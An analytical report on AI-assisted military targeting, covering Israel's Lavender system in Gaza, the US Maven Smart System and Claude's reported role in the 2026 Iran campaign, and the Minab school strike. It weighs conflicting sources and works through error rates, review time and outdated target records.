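The main source on Lavender is +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), for which the journalist Yuval Abraham interviewed six unnamed intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with these tools. The magazine also shared their accounts with the Guardian (Fortune, 2024), so the Guardian's coverage is not an independent source. The IDF's answers below come from its own page on the subject, its comments to the magazine and its full statement in the Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024).

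| Claim | Officers behind it | IDF's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Lavender marked up to 37,000 people | Four | No such kill list exists |
| A spot check found the marks 90% accurate | Number not given | No accuracy figure; staff verify the data |
| An officer spent about 20 seconds on each name | One | An analyst must examine each target independently |
| Up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths were acceptable per junior militant | Two | Commanders assess each strike individually |
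| Junior militants were attacked only with unguided bombs | Three | Most munitions used are precision-guided |

Some of the IDF's answers are compatible with the officers' claims. The IDF could use guided bombs in most strikes and still reserve unguided ones for junior militants. Its statements also mainly describe the procedures it requires, while the officers describe what they did in the autumn of 2023, when units may not have followed them.

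The IDF told the Guardian that it doesn't use an AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". This is hard to reconcile with a February 2023 lecture in which the head of data science and AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described a machine learning tool "for finding new terrorists". Human Rights Watch (2024) believes this tool was either Lavender or another built on the same technology. The lecture is strong evidence that the military had this type of software, because the speaker ran the unit that worked on it and spoke before the controversy began. It doesn't show how officers used the software after 7 October.

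The officers' accounts also leave the timing unclear. The officers say the army allowed them to adopt Lavender's lists automatically about two weeks into the war. One says the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only "the first week or two", while another says tens of thousands of names entered the tracking system some weeks later. The number of strikes that began with Lavender marking someone as a target could therefore range from fairly small to many thousands.

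The Lavender reports changed outside opinion, including at RUSI, a defence research institute in London. RUSI's *Israel's Targeting AI* said it was much more likely that software found patterns in the data and humans created the targets. After the officers' accounts appeared, RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* acknowledged that they challenged many assumptions, but added that nobody could fully judge the accounts unless the IDF opened its systems. Human Rights Watch's *Gaza* says the military had not answered the detailed questions the organisation sent in May 2024.

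### From phone records to a score

According to the officers, engineers gave Lavender data on known militants, and the software learned which characteristics those militants shared. It then looked for the same characteristics in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. A book by the commander of Unit 8200 suggests these might include belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant, or often changing phones or addresses, which civilians also do in a war.

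Human Rights Watch identifies the method in the lecture as positive-unlabelled learning. Engineers label some people as militants, but nobody labels the rest as civilians, since some of them are militants whom the army hasn't found. A standard way to turn such data into a probability is:

share who are militants = share who are *known* militants / c

Here c is the fraction of all militants whom the army already knows. Suppose 6 percent of the people with a certain pattern of calls are known militants. If the army knows one militant in ten, the formula gives a 60 percent chance that a person with that pattern is a militant. If it knows one in five, the chance is 30 percent. The army's data are the same in both cases, and it can't observe c directly.

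The formula also depends on unknown militants behaving like known ones. One senior officer, whom the magazine calls B., said that Israel did not routinely track junior operatives before the war. The training examples may therefore have come mostly from more important members, while the army used the software mostly to find junior ones. This mismatch, known as distribution shift, would make the scores least reliable for the junior operatives Lavender was supposed to identify.

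Another source, who had worked with the team that trained Lavender, said its training examples included employees of Hamas's Internal Security Ministry and civil defence workers. A model trained on rescue workers' phone records will give high scores to other people who communicate like them. Officers reported that Lavender mistakenly marked police and civil defence staff, militants' relatives, and people who shared a militant's name and nickname.

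The IDF says its analysts use these tools to choose whom to investigate. Positive-unlabelled learning is a reasonable method for that, but a poor basis for deciding whom to kill without an investigation.

### What a 10 percent error rate means

Before the army approved automatic use, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred marked people and found that 90 percent were affiliated with Hamas. If the remaining 10 percent were errors and the same rate applied to all 37,000 names, Lavender wrongly marked 3,700 people before any human check. That is about 0.16 percent of Gaza's population, so software can correctly clear more than 99.8 percent of civilians and still mark thousands of them. Not everyone on the list was attacked, so the 3,700 figure is not an estimate of deaths.

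The size of the sample adds a little uncertainty. If staff checked 300 names and found 30 errors, the true rate could plausibly be between 7 and 14 percent, or about 2,600 to 5,200 people.

The definition of a militant matters more. The magazine says the sample was checked for affiliation with Hamas, but elsewhere treats the result as the share who belonged to its military wing. Hamas also ran Gaza's government, so a police clerk could be affiliated with it without being a fighter. If the checkers counted such people as correct, the error rate for identifying fighters was above 10 percent.

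The threshold also changed. B. said that the total depended on "where you set the bar", that it peaked at 37,000, and that officers attacked people with lower scores on days without enough targets. Lowering the threshold adds less certain identifications, so a check done at a higher threshold provides little evidence of their accuracy. The second and third rows below use invented figures to show how far the total could move.

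| Assumption | People wrongly marked |
|---|---|
| 10% of all 37,000 names are wrong | 3,700 |
| As above, but one in ten "correct" names worked for Hamas's government and did not fight | About 7,000 |
| 10% of the first 20,000 names are wrong, and 30% of 17,000 added at a lower threshold | 7,100 |

Israel's own estimate of Hamas's size is another reason for caution. If Lavender was right about 90 percent of the 37,000 people it marked, it had found about 33,300 militants, but Israel put Hamas's membership in Gaza at about 30,000. Members of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller group that Lavender also covered, might account for the difference. Even so, the software would have had to find nearly every militant in Gaza, which seems unlikely because Israel had barely tracked the junior ones. A broad definition of a militant or an error rate above 10 percent would explain the figures more easily.

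How analysts checked the names is just as important. If they used the same phone data as Lavender, they would also mistake a man who had bought a militant's old phone for a militant. If they saw Lavender's score first, automation bias would push them to agree with it. A better check would mix people Lavender had marked with people it had not, hide the scores and use separate evidence, such as captured membership records. The officers did not describe the procedure in enough detail to show which method was used.

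Sylvia (2025) argues that even with accurate software, a low threshold could make a campaign "effectively indiscriminate". Before anyone reviews an individual name, the people who set the threshold have therefore decided how many civilians the system puts at risk.

### From a name to a house

Officers had to find people on the list before attacking them. They entered names into a tracking system called Where's Daddy?, which followed phones and sent an alert when a marked man seemed to have come home. One officer said he had added about 1,200 people to the system on his own initiative because the number of attacks was falling.

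This step introduces errors that a check of the names can't catch. According to B., the most common mistake was that a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or a stranger, and the air force bombed that person's home. Lavender could have marked the militant correctly in such a case. Human Rights Watch considers phone location too inaccurate to establish that a specific person is in a specific place. +972 Magazine also reports that the air force sometimes bombed a house when the target wasn't inside, because officers had not verified his location in real time.

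Most of the danger to civilians came from decisions unrelated to Lavender's accuracy. Officers said the army preferred to attack men at home, often at night with their families present, because the men were easier to find there. They said the army at one point permitted up to 15 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior militant, then lowered the limit to five and later raised it again.

Suppose 100 strikes each kill a man marked by Lavender and five civilians near him, and 10 of the marked men are themselves civilians. The strikes kill 510 civilians in all. Perfect identification would prevent the 10 mistaken strikes and save 60 of those civilians. The other 450 would still die in strikes on correctly identified militants. On these assumptions, lowering the limit on civilian deaths per strike from five to one would save far more lives than eliminating every error in Lavender.

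The IDF denies that it set such limits by category, and says commanders weigh the military advantage of each strike against the expected harm. It also says that Hamas places its fighters and equipment among civilians. The officers who spoke to the magazine partly confirmed this, but said that no military activity was taking place in most of the homes they marked.

### When approval is nominal

Defenders and critics of the target-recommendation tools agree that a person approved the strikes. Human Rights Watch, a severe critic, says the tools are not autonomous weapons because a human decides separately whether to attack. The officers were "in the loop", as that term is used for drone wingmen. Whether their approval protected anyone depends on what they knew, how long they had to decide and whether they could reject a strike.

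The officers said they did not have to look at the raw intelligence or find out why Lavender had marked someone. For junior militants, the only required identity check was confirming that the target was a man, because the armed groups have no women in their military wings. Officers could do this by listening to a voice on the phone. The check would not catch a man marked by mistake.

B. spent about 20 seconds on each name and handled dozens a day. He said he had "zero added value as a human", apart from being a stamp of approval. At 20 seconds per name, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours.

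Proper checks were possible despite the number of names. Two hundred analysts working ten hours a day could have spent an hour on each of the 37,000 names in less than three weeks. The targets division alone had hundreds of staff, though they had other work. One officer defended the short checks as a choice, saying that a junior militant wasn't worth the manpower. If the short checks were a choice, commanders could have required longer reviews and accepted fewer strikes in the first weeks.

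The officers' authority to refuse a target is the least documented part of the process. They said the army asked them to treat Lavender's output essentially as an order, and B. recalled superiors shouting for more targets. A member of the targets division told +972 Magazine that the division judged its staff by how many targets they produced. Officers may therefore have had a formal right to reject a name but strong reasons not to use it. A fixed limit on civilian deaths apparently stopped strikes that individual judgement had not. B. said that when the limit fell to five, attacks became "really difficult" because officers could not bomb a house with the whole family at home.

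The IDF describes three layers of human control. An analyst identifies the target, an authorised intelligence officer approves it, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. If each independently caught half the errors that reached them, 3,700 wrong names would fall to about 460. If only the analyst did, and the other two trusted the result, 1,850 would remain. The NZ Herald cites a former senior military official who said that reports to senior leaders did not indicate whether a finding came from an analyst or an AI system. A commander who doesn't know that software produced a finding has no particular reason to question it. The Jerusalem Post, summarising a Washington Post investigation, reported that senior officers also argued about whether the recommendations received enough scrutiny.

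B. made the best case for relying on the software when he said he trusted a statistical system more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago". Grief and anger do distort judgement, and no one has published an error rate for Israeli analysts working without Lavender, so they might have done worse. But even with Lavender, angry people still set the score threshold and the permitted number of civilian deaths.

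Human approval of a suggested target is nominal if the reviewer would have approved it whether or not it was the right target. The IDF could show that its reviews are not nominal by releasing the share of suggestions that analysts reject, their reasons for rejecting them, and the median time they spend on each suggestion. It could release this information without revealing any intelligence source.

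### Later analysis and new systems

Legal criticism has increasingly focused on the procedure as a whole. In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with the German outlet netzpolitik.org, the researchers Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak discuss an analysis which concludes that Lavender violates international humanitarian law. The title fairly describes the procedure the officers reported, because an army that expects one in ten of the system's identifications to be wrong, and checks only the target's sex, can predict roughly how many civilians it will attack. The legal conclusion therefore depends on the same disputed facts, since the criticism is much weaker if analysts investigate every name, as the IDF says they do.

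Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, argues that AI made mass bombardment look like thousands of legally defensible decisions. In his account, political leaders wanted large-scale destruction and the software supplied the individual justifications, whereas the usual worry about automation is that software displaces human judgement. The "power targets" lend this view some support, because officers said they searched for a floor with some link to Hamas to justify bringing down a whole tower.

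*Soykırımcı İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze'deki kitlesel yıkımını sistematik hale*, from Turkey's openly hostile state broadcaster TRT Haber, summarizes the magazine's findings and adds the claim that by August 2026 the Israeli military had examined only about 150 cases out of tens of thousands of strikes, and that no senior officer had faced trial. It also claims that the military records as a terrorist everyone it kills after a Lavender mark. If that is true, the IDF can't learn Lavender's error rate from its strikes, just as an air force can't count false alarms if nobody inspects the parts that mechanics remove.

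The IDF has expanded its use of AI. In December 2025 it set up an AI division, which has since supplied systems to the air force, according to CTech. A senior official told ynet that the air force was using AI to plan and coordinate strikes in Iran and Lebanon, and that some AI agents were already in use in classified systems. In 2024, officers told +972 Magazine that the army had stopped mass-producing junior targets for attacks on homes in Gaza, partly because of American pressure. By then, most homes in Gaza were already damaged or destroyed, and the databases that linked people to them were much less useful.

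## AI-assisted targeting in the 2026 air campaign against Iran

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began bombing Iran. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and their planners used the Maven Smart System, made by the data company Palantir, to help choose and prepare them. Unlike in the simulated DASH experiments, a bad plan in Iran could kill people. Al-Monitor (2026) reports that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how Maven performed in the war.

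### From data feed to strike order

The US military started Project Maven in 2017 because its drones recorded far more video than analysts could watch. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, distinguishes the wider Maven programme from the Maven Smart System. The programme includes the models that recognise objects in pictures, while the Maven Smart System is the platform on which staff see the results and act on them. The paper relies partly on unpublished Palantir documents and official demonstrations, so it is better evidence of what the software can do than of how staff used it in this war.

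A single map combines satellite pictures, drone video, radar readings, intercepted signals and documents. Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024. In Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*, Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who has written a book about Maven, compares the map to "Google Earth for war". She says its white dots carry details such as coordinates, elevation and whether an object is friendly.

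Some possible targets come from computer vision models trained on labelled pictures. The models put a yellow box around a vehicle or other object, and an analyst confirms or corrects the label. Other targets come from records of known sites, chiefly the Defense Intelligence Agency's target database. Each database entry has a number and an agency responsible for keeping the entry current, according to *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), a Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer.

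Automated detection matters most for targets that move, such as missile launchers. A headquarters stays in place, and its entry in a target database may be years old. American planners had been developing targets for a war with Iran for decades, so many of the first day's strikes probably began with existing database entries rather than new automated detections.

The Post's unnamed sources said that before the war, Maven suggested targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. The software can also match weapons to targets. In public demonstrations, a user selects a target and compares nearby aircraft or other weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, also described courses of action that cover the direction of attack and the munitions. Together these choices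 make up a strike package, the combination of aircraft, weapons and support for one attack. The user can then order the strike and watch its effects on the same screen.

Stanley called this "revolutionary" because staff used to move detections by hand between eight or nine systems. They could mistype a coordinate at each transfer. Joining the systems should prevent some of these errors, but it also gives staff fewer chances to re-examine the target.

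People still have to approve the result. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes a process in which intelligence staff compile possible targets and a no-strike list of places such as schools. A specialist matches weapons to the targets, a lawyer advises the commander, and planners turn the list into a war plan. A former official told the Post that a three-star general or admiral usually gives approval. Reviewing 1,000 targets for five minutes each would take an officer 83 hours, so in practice he relies on checks his staff have already made.

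Those checks come after a list of proposed targets has been prepared. Staff once spent hours preparing such a list, but Maven cut much of that work to several minutes, according to officials cited in the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

CSIS claims that Maven can speed up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". Its best evidence is that, in exercises in 2023 and 2024, an Army corps with about 20 people in its targeting cell matched the performance of a celebrated cell from the 2003 Iraq war, which had more than 2,000. But CSIS gives no error rate for either cell. CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition* studies how the corps and its suppliers developed Maven in those exercises, and deliberately leaves out how it works in operations.

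### The Air Force's part

US Central Command, the joint headquarters for the Middle East, ran the American campaign. Its operations staff turn the war plan into air tasking orders, which assign units their targets, timing and weapons. Air Force jets such as the F-15E flew over Iran, but the published strike totals don't separate Air Force strikes from those of the Navy, which fires Tomahawk cruise missiles.

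A crew can call off an attack if a bus pulls up beside the target, but from several miles away it can't tell whether an office building still houses the unit named in the order. The Air Force depends on intelligence staff elsewhere to determine that.

### What Claude was reported to do

Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, to classified networks, and Claude has since powered Maven's language tools. Hours before the attack on Iran, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, in a dispute over the limits Anthropic sets on military use, but the military could not remove it that quickly.

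Reporters disagree about what Claude did. Olson (2026), in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that Central Command used Claude for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios". Military Times adds that Claude ranks targets by importance and drafts a legal justification for each strike. Defense One disputes part of this, arguing that Claude helps coordinate Maven's other models and makes them simpler for operators to use, but doesn't recommend targets itself. Maven could already detect objects and assess damage before it had a language model.

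These accounts may describe the same process. If an officer typed a request for every missile battery near the coast, ranked by importance, Claude might turn the request into a database search, and a separate program might rank the results. One reporter could fairly write that Claude produced a ranked target list, and another that Claude was only the interface.

Claude's exact role still matters for safety. If it only runs searches, its likely mistake is a wrong filter that leaves out some batteries or includes some radar stations. If it writes the intelligence assessment, it could add a false statement that no analyst made. A fluent legal justification or explanation of a battle plan could also make a bad target easier to approve.

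Officials have confirmed much less than the press has reported. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, said on 11 March that his forces were using "a variety of advanced AI tools" and that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot. DefenseScoop noted that he didn't name any system. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, later said that the department had depended on a single AI vendor, and CSIS links his remarks to the difficulty of replacing Anthropic. In its lawsuit against the administration, Anthropic itself cited press reports for the claim that its tools had helped in the attack. Claude's presence in Maven is well established, but accounts of what it did in this war come mainly from unnamed sources.

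### Targets suggested, approved and struck

The figure of 1,000 in 24 hours counts targets that American forces struck. Later totals show how the pace changed.

| Date in 2026 | Targets struck | Whose strikes | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | Over 1,000 | US | Central Command, in many outlets |
| 5 March | Over 2,000 | US | Bloomberg |
| 11 March | 5,500 | US | The Philadelphia Inquirer |
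| 13 March | Over 15,000 | US and Israel | CSIS |
| 31 March | 11,000 | US | Democracy Now! |
| First 38 days | Over 13,000 | US | White House, cited by Klare |

After the first day, American forces averaged about 320 targets a day (12,000 over 37 days). That fits the CSIS estimate, cited by Al-Monitor, of 300 to 500 a day once the campaign had settled. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) says the total reached 13,000 after one month, but the White House figure of 13,000 covers 38 days, and the total on day 32 was 11,000.

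CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* gives a joint total of 15,000 targets by 13 March, which is harder to reconcile with the other figures. The Post reported on 11 March that the United States had hit 5,500 targets and Israel 3,400, or 8,900 together. The two countries would have had to hit about 3,000 a day to reach 15,000 two days later. The Israeli military had made over 6,000 strikes on its 3,400 targets, so the joint total may combine Israeli strikes with American targets.

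Press accounts also confuse the targets AI suggested with the targets struck. The Post wrote that Maven, powered by Claude, had suggested "hundreds of targets", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare*. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reported this as roughly 1,000 targets suggested by Claude on the first day, apparently because the writer mistook the number struck for the number suggested. Manson says the thousand strikes were not "exclusively down to AI".

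The New Indian Express, summarising a Bloomberg investigation, reports that staff had to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets within days. This is the closest available figure for approvals, and nobody has published how many targets staff rejected. If they approved 1,000 of 1,050 suggestions, for example, either the suggestions were excellent or the review was weak. Approving 1,000 of 4,000 would show that staff were exercising judgement, but the suggestions would look much worse.

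Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 afterwards. CSIS says the first day's strikes were ten times what was possible before Maven. But Cooper called the assault nearly "double the scale" of the one on Iraq in 2003, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). The 2003 campaign took place long before Maven, so both comparisons can be true only if they measure different things. The tenfold gain probably describes how fast a given number of staff can process targets.

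Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, claimed that planning about 1,000 targets for the Iraq war took 50 to 100 people six months, whereas one person did the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks for this war. Working twelve hours a day, that person would have had about five minutes per target. Sankar offered this as a measure of productivity, and other people presumably reviewed the results, but the figure is worrying if anyone counts those five minutes as a check.

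If Maven could process 5,000 targets a day, it wasn't what limited the campaign to about 320 strikes a day. CSIS points to aircraft maintenance, tired crews and a shrinking target list, since staff need time to identify new targets and confirm what they are. By July, Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the list was mostly exhausted. After the opening day, commanders could therefore probably have spent longer checking targets without slowing the campaign much. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

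### The 60 percent figure

In the most widely quoted accuracy figures, Maven correctly identifies about 60 percent of objects, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and its score drops below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. Military Times attributes these figures to Pentagon data in a 2024 Bloomberg report but doesn't say when the test took place, what objects it covered or how many pictures the testers used. The data were at least a year old when the war began, and no newer public measurement appears to have replaced them.

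Without a description of the task, "60 percent" could mean very different things. For example, in a set of pictures containing 100 missile launchers, one model might mark 60 launchers and nothing else, while another marks all 100 along with 67 ordinary lorries. Someone could call either model 60 percent accurate, because the first finds 60 percent of the launchers and 60 percent of the second one's marks are right. The first model misses 40 launchers, but only the second is an obvious danger to civilians, because it shows an analyst 67 lorries as possible targets.

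The comparison with people is also incomplete. Analysts review Maven's labels, so a commander needs to know how accurate analysts are with Maven, compared with analysts who have the same time and no software. Analysts using Maven might beat 84 percent because the software finds things they would have missed, or fall below it because of automation bias. The drop in accuracy in bad weather is more useful, since a commander can use it to decide when to give the detections less weight.

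Manson's history of the programme suggests that the models have improved. In one early case, Microsoft found finer categories too hard and settled for two, people and vehicles. The label "person" doesn't help an officer tell a fighter from a child. From 2022 the US used Maven to find Russian equipment for Ukraine, and Manson's sources told her that it located mobile missile launchers far better than the Ukrainians could. In one case Ukrainian forces hit a launcher 18 minutes after the Americans reported it, but one success doesn't establish a success rate.

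Camouflage may have been less of a problem for automatic targeting in Iran than it is in Ukraine. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures fewer than half of the targets at the front because the rest are camouflaged. He thinks it works better in large offensives against targets that are not hidden, which may include many of Iran's fixed bases.

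Results from real strikes would be better evidence than any of this, but the US military may be unable to produce them. A spokesperson said the military had "no way of knowing" whether particular airstrikes had relied on AI, according to *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) by Airwars, a group that tracks civilian casualties. Without a record of which strikes used AI, nobody can compare errors in those strikes with errors in others. Larry Lewis, who used to advise the Pentagon on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is whether "anyone checks the answer afterwards".

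*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an outside study of Maven's early uses in Somalia, found no evidence that the technology reduced civilian harm, which rose after its introduction. This counts against the claim that AI makes strikes more precise, but it doesn't show that Maven caused the rise, because commanders may have changed the number or type of strikes over the same period.

### The Air Force's 2021 test

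An older Air Force test shows why a model's confidence is a poor substitute for measured accuracy. In December 2021, Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson described an experimental target-recognition program that had done well under perfect conditions (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2021). Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports that the program first received data from a sensor that looked for a single surface-to-surface missile from an oblique angle. Testers then gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead.

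The program was right about 25 percent of the time on the new data, but its confidence was 90 percent. An officer who trusted that figure would expect about 10 mistakes in 100 identifications, when there would be about 75. Simpson called the program "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data. The general problem is distribution shift, a difference between the data a program was trained on and the data it is used on. The sensor angle and the number of missiles changed together, so the result doesn't show which of them caused the failure.

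Military Times describes the 25 percent as accuracy "in real conditions", which overstates it, since Defense One describes a test in which the sensor data changed. The program was also experimental and is now five years old, so its score is no guide to Maven's accuracy in Iran. But training images are still hard to get, which was the problem behind the low score. Developers of driverless cars can film more pedestrians, whereas the Air Force can't easily photograph enemy missiles from every angle. Developers can generate artificial images to fill the gaps, but they need real ones to check whether the training worked.

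A model's confidence scores are useful only if testers have checked them against results. If a model labels a thousand objects with 90 percent confidence, about 900 of those labels should be right. Testers have to repeat the check for each new sensor, and until they do, the software shouldn't show officers a percentage.

### A correct detection can be a wrong target

During the October 2019 raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, Maven detected a vehicle in the Syrian village of Barisha that American analysts had missed. The ground commander called in an attack that killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat. He said they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. Shabibi (2026) reports in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* that the US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

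If Barakat is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle that people had missed. The mistake was about who was inside, which a picture of a car on a road at night can't show, so better object recognition would have put the same yellow box around the vehicle.

A building's identity depends on its current use. A model could correctly mark every building in Iran and still miss that a former barracks had become a clinic. Someone has to compare the database entry with recent images, local maps and other intelligence. Most accounts of the American strike on a school in Minab, on the first day of the war, describe a failure to identify the building's current use rather than an error in object recognition.

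A strike on a correctly identified target can still be unlawful. Under the laws of war, attackers must direct strikes at military objectives, take feasible precautions to verify them, and refrain if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Bombing a correctly identified headquarters at noon may be unlawful if it stands beside a crowded hospital. A commander who hits the wrong building may not have broken the law if he made every feasible check and was still deceived. An accuracy rate for object recognition is therefore not enough to determine whether a strike was lawful, which depends on what the commander knew, what else he could have checked and how many people he expected to be nearby.

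### One wrong target in a thousand

Out-of-date records can cause wrong strikes even when the database is nearly perfect. Suppose 10 of 1,000 target entries (1 percent) are out of date, and human review catches 90 percent of those. On average, one wrong target remains. If each outdated entry independently has a 10 percent chance of passing review, the chance that at least one does is about 65 percent (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

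The table extends the example to 13,000 targets, about the number that American forces struck in the first 38 days. All the percentages are assumptions, not estimates of what happened.

| Entries out of date | Share that review catches | Wrong targets per 1,000 | Wrong targets per 13,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 1 | 13 |
| 1% | 50% | 5 | 65 |
| 5% | 90% | 5 | 65 |
| 5% | 50% | 25 | 325 |

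A force that strikes more targets with the same error rates will hit more wrong ones, and the number will rise further if faster work also makes review worse. Not every wrong target is full of civilians, since an outdated entry may point to an empty warehouse. A second review of the same outdated entry may miss the same errors as the first.

The military could measure both percentages. Analysts could check a random sample of database entries against current pictures. If they checked 300 and found three out of date, the true share would plausibly lie between 0.2 and 3 percent. That range is too wide for planning a campaign of thousands of strikes, so they would need a larger sample. To measure the review, they could plant outdated entries in a practice target list and give reviewers no more time than they would have in a war. The same method would suit DASH.

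## The strike on the Minab school

On 28 February 2026, in the first hours of the American and Israeli campaign against Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in the southern city of Minab. More than 150 people died, most of them children. They were killed by Tomahawk cruise missiles, which the US Navy fires, but the school became a target through the same process that chose targets for Air Force jets. An F-15E crew sent to those coordinates would have had the same wrong description of the building.

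### Who died

Nobody had produced a complete list of the dead by July, according to an Associated Press reconstruction in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The highest detailed count comes from Iranian state media, according to *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (Cohen, CNN, 2026). *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) gives the prosecutor's count, and *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) cites a count by independent investigators.

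| Whose count | Dead | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian state media, quoted by Cohen | 182 | 168 |
| Minab's prosecutor, April | 156 | 120 |
| Independent investigators, quoted by Shalev | 157 | 123 |
| Bloomberg, June | Nearly 200 | About 120 |
| Bloomberg, September | More than 150 | At least 123 |

The prosecutor's figure is the most useful because he broke it down into 73 boys, 47 girls, 26 teachers, seven parents, an unborn child, a bus driver and a technician from a nearby clinic. It is also 26 lower than the state media figure, so he was probably not trying to inflate the toll.

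In Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026), the Iranian-American journalist Banafsheh Zand doubted the early reports, saying that only regime sources had confirmed the death toll and asking what 65 boys were doing in a girls' school. Her first point was fair, and most of the counts still depend on Iranian officials. The boys' presence is now easier to explain, since the prosecutor counted more dead boys than girls and the school evidently taught both.

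### What is established, and by whom

Weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, a missile Iran does not possess, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. President Trump suggested in March that Iran might have some Tomahawks, but no American official has offered evidence for that. Shalev reports that Admiral Cooper, the head of Central Command, conceded in May that the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. Despite this evidence, Trump said in late June that he had seen nothing to make him believe the United States was responsible.

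The missiles also seem to have hit the points they were aimed at. An NPR analysis carried by Michigan Public (2026) found that strikes had hit half a dozen other buildings in the neighbouring Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps compound. Jeffrey Lewis, a specialist in satellite imagery, saw "very precise targeting". A precise hit on a school suggests a mistake in the target record or in how people checked it, rather than a guidance fault. Human Rights Watch (2026) called for a war crimes investigation after verifying 14 videos and photographs of the aftermath and reviewing about 40 satellite images from the past 25 years.

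Outsiders know much less about how the school became a target. The Pentagon has published no findings, so the accounts of its targeting process come from unnamed officials who spoke to Bloomberg, CNN, the New York Times and the Washington Post. Those who described the inquiry to Bloomberg said they couldn't share everything. The building's history is better established because anyone can buy the satellite images.

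### A school that stayed on the target list

In pictures from 2013, the school and the Guard base form a single compound. By 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. Bloomberg's September investigation, carried by the Los Angeles Times, reported that the walls and entrances were completed in 2017. It also described a 2018 picture showing brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground.

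Some residents still thought of the school as part of the base. In messages collected by The Insider's *What bastard builds a school inside a military base?*, one resident wrote that a Guard munitions warehouse stood behind the school. A munitions warehouse can be a lawful target, but its presence does not make a nearby school a lawful target.

It is unclear what the American records called the building. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that one person told the Washington Post it was on the target list as a factory, and another mentioned an arms depot in the same area. Bloomberg's sources describe the listed site as a Guard naval facility.

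After 2017, anyone who looked carefully at a recent picture would probably have caught the mistake. An internet search might also have caught it, although an analyst would still have had to connect the school's name with the building at those coordinates. The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* shows that the school had a website and had been online for years.

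One analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), which carries an earlier Bloomberg report. The New York Times reported that the analyst thought the building looked like a school and told one other person. Staff reviewed the building several more times in later years without updating its entry.

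The official database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and often relies on people typing in updates. GAO found in 2020 that it had "long-standing deficiencies" and could not meet current needs. Its more automated successor, MARS, is years behind schedule. Both are in use, but MIDB is still the authority under the Pentagon's targeting doctrine, which was revised in April 2026. At least two tools that analysts use to comment on imagery have historically not been connected to MIDB.

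MIDB also holds the no-strike lists of protected places, so a single missing correction may have both left the building on the list of possible targets and kept it off the no-strike list.

Replacing MIDB with MARS would prevent this kind of error only if analysts' remarks reach the new database and someone is responsible for acting on them. A useful rule would be to suspend a building's target entry after any remark about its purpose, until the responsible agency accepts or rejects the change. That rule would have stopped the strike even if the agency had taken seven years to answer.

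Targeting officials used pictures that nobody had updated in seven years, according to the New York Times. That would date them to about 2019, when the dividing wall and playground were already visible. If that date is right, the pictures on file showed a school, which weakens old imagery as an explanation for the strike. In that case, the reviewers either misread the pictures or relied on the label in the database. Officials could have avoided both problems by asking someone who hadn't seen the label to describe the building.

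### The last days before the strike

Updating target records takes a long time. When relations with North Korea worsened in 2017, American intelligence staff began updating several thousand outdated targets there. The critical information took them more than a year, the Los Angeles Times reports.

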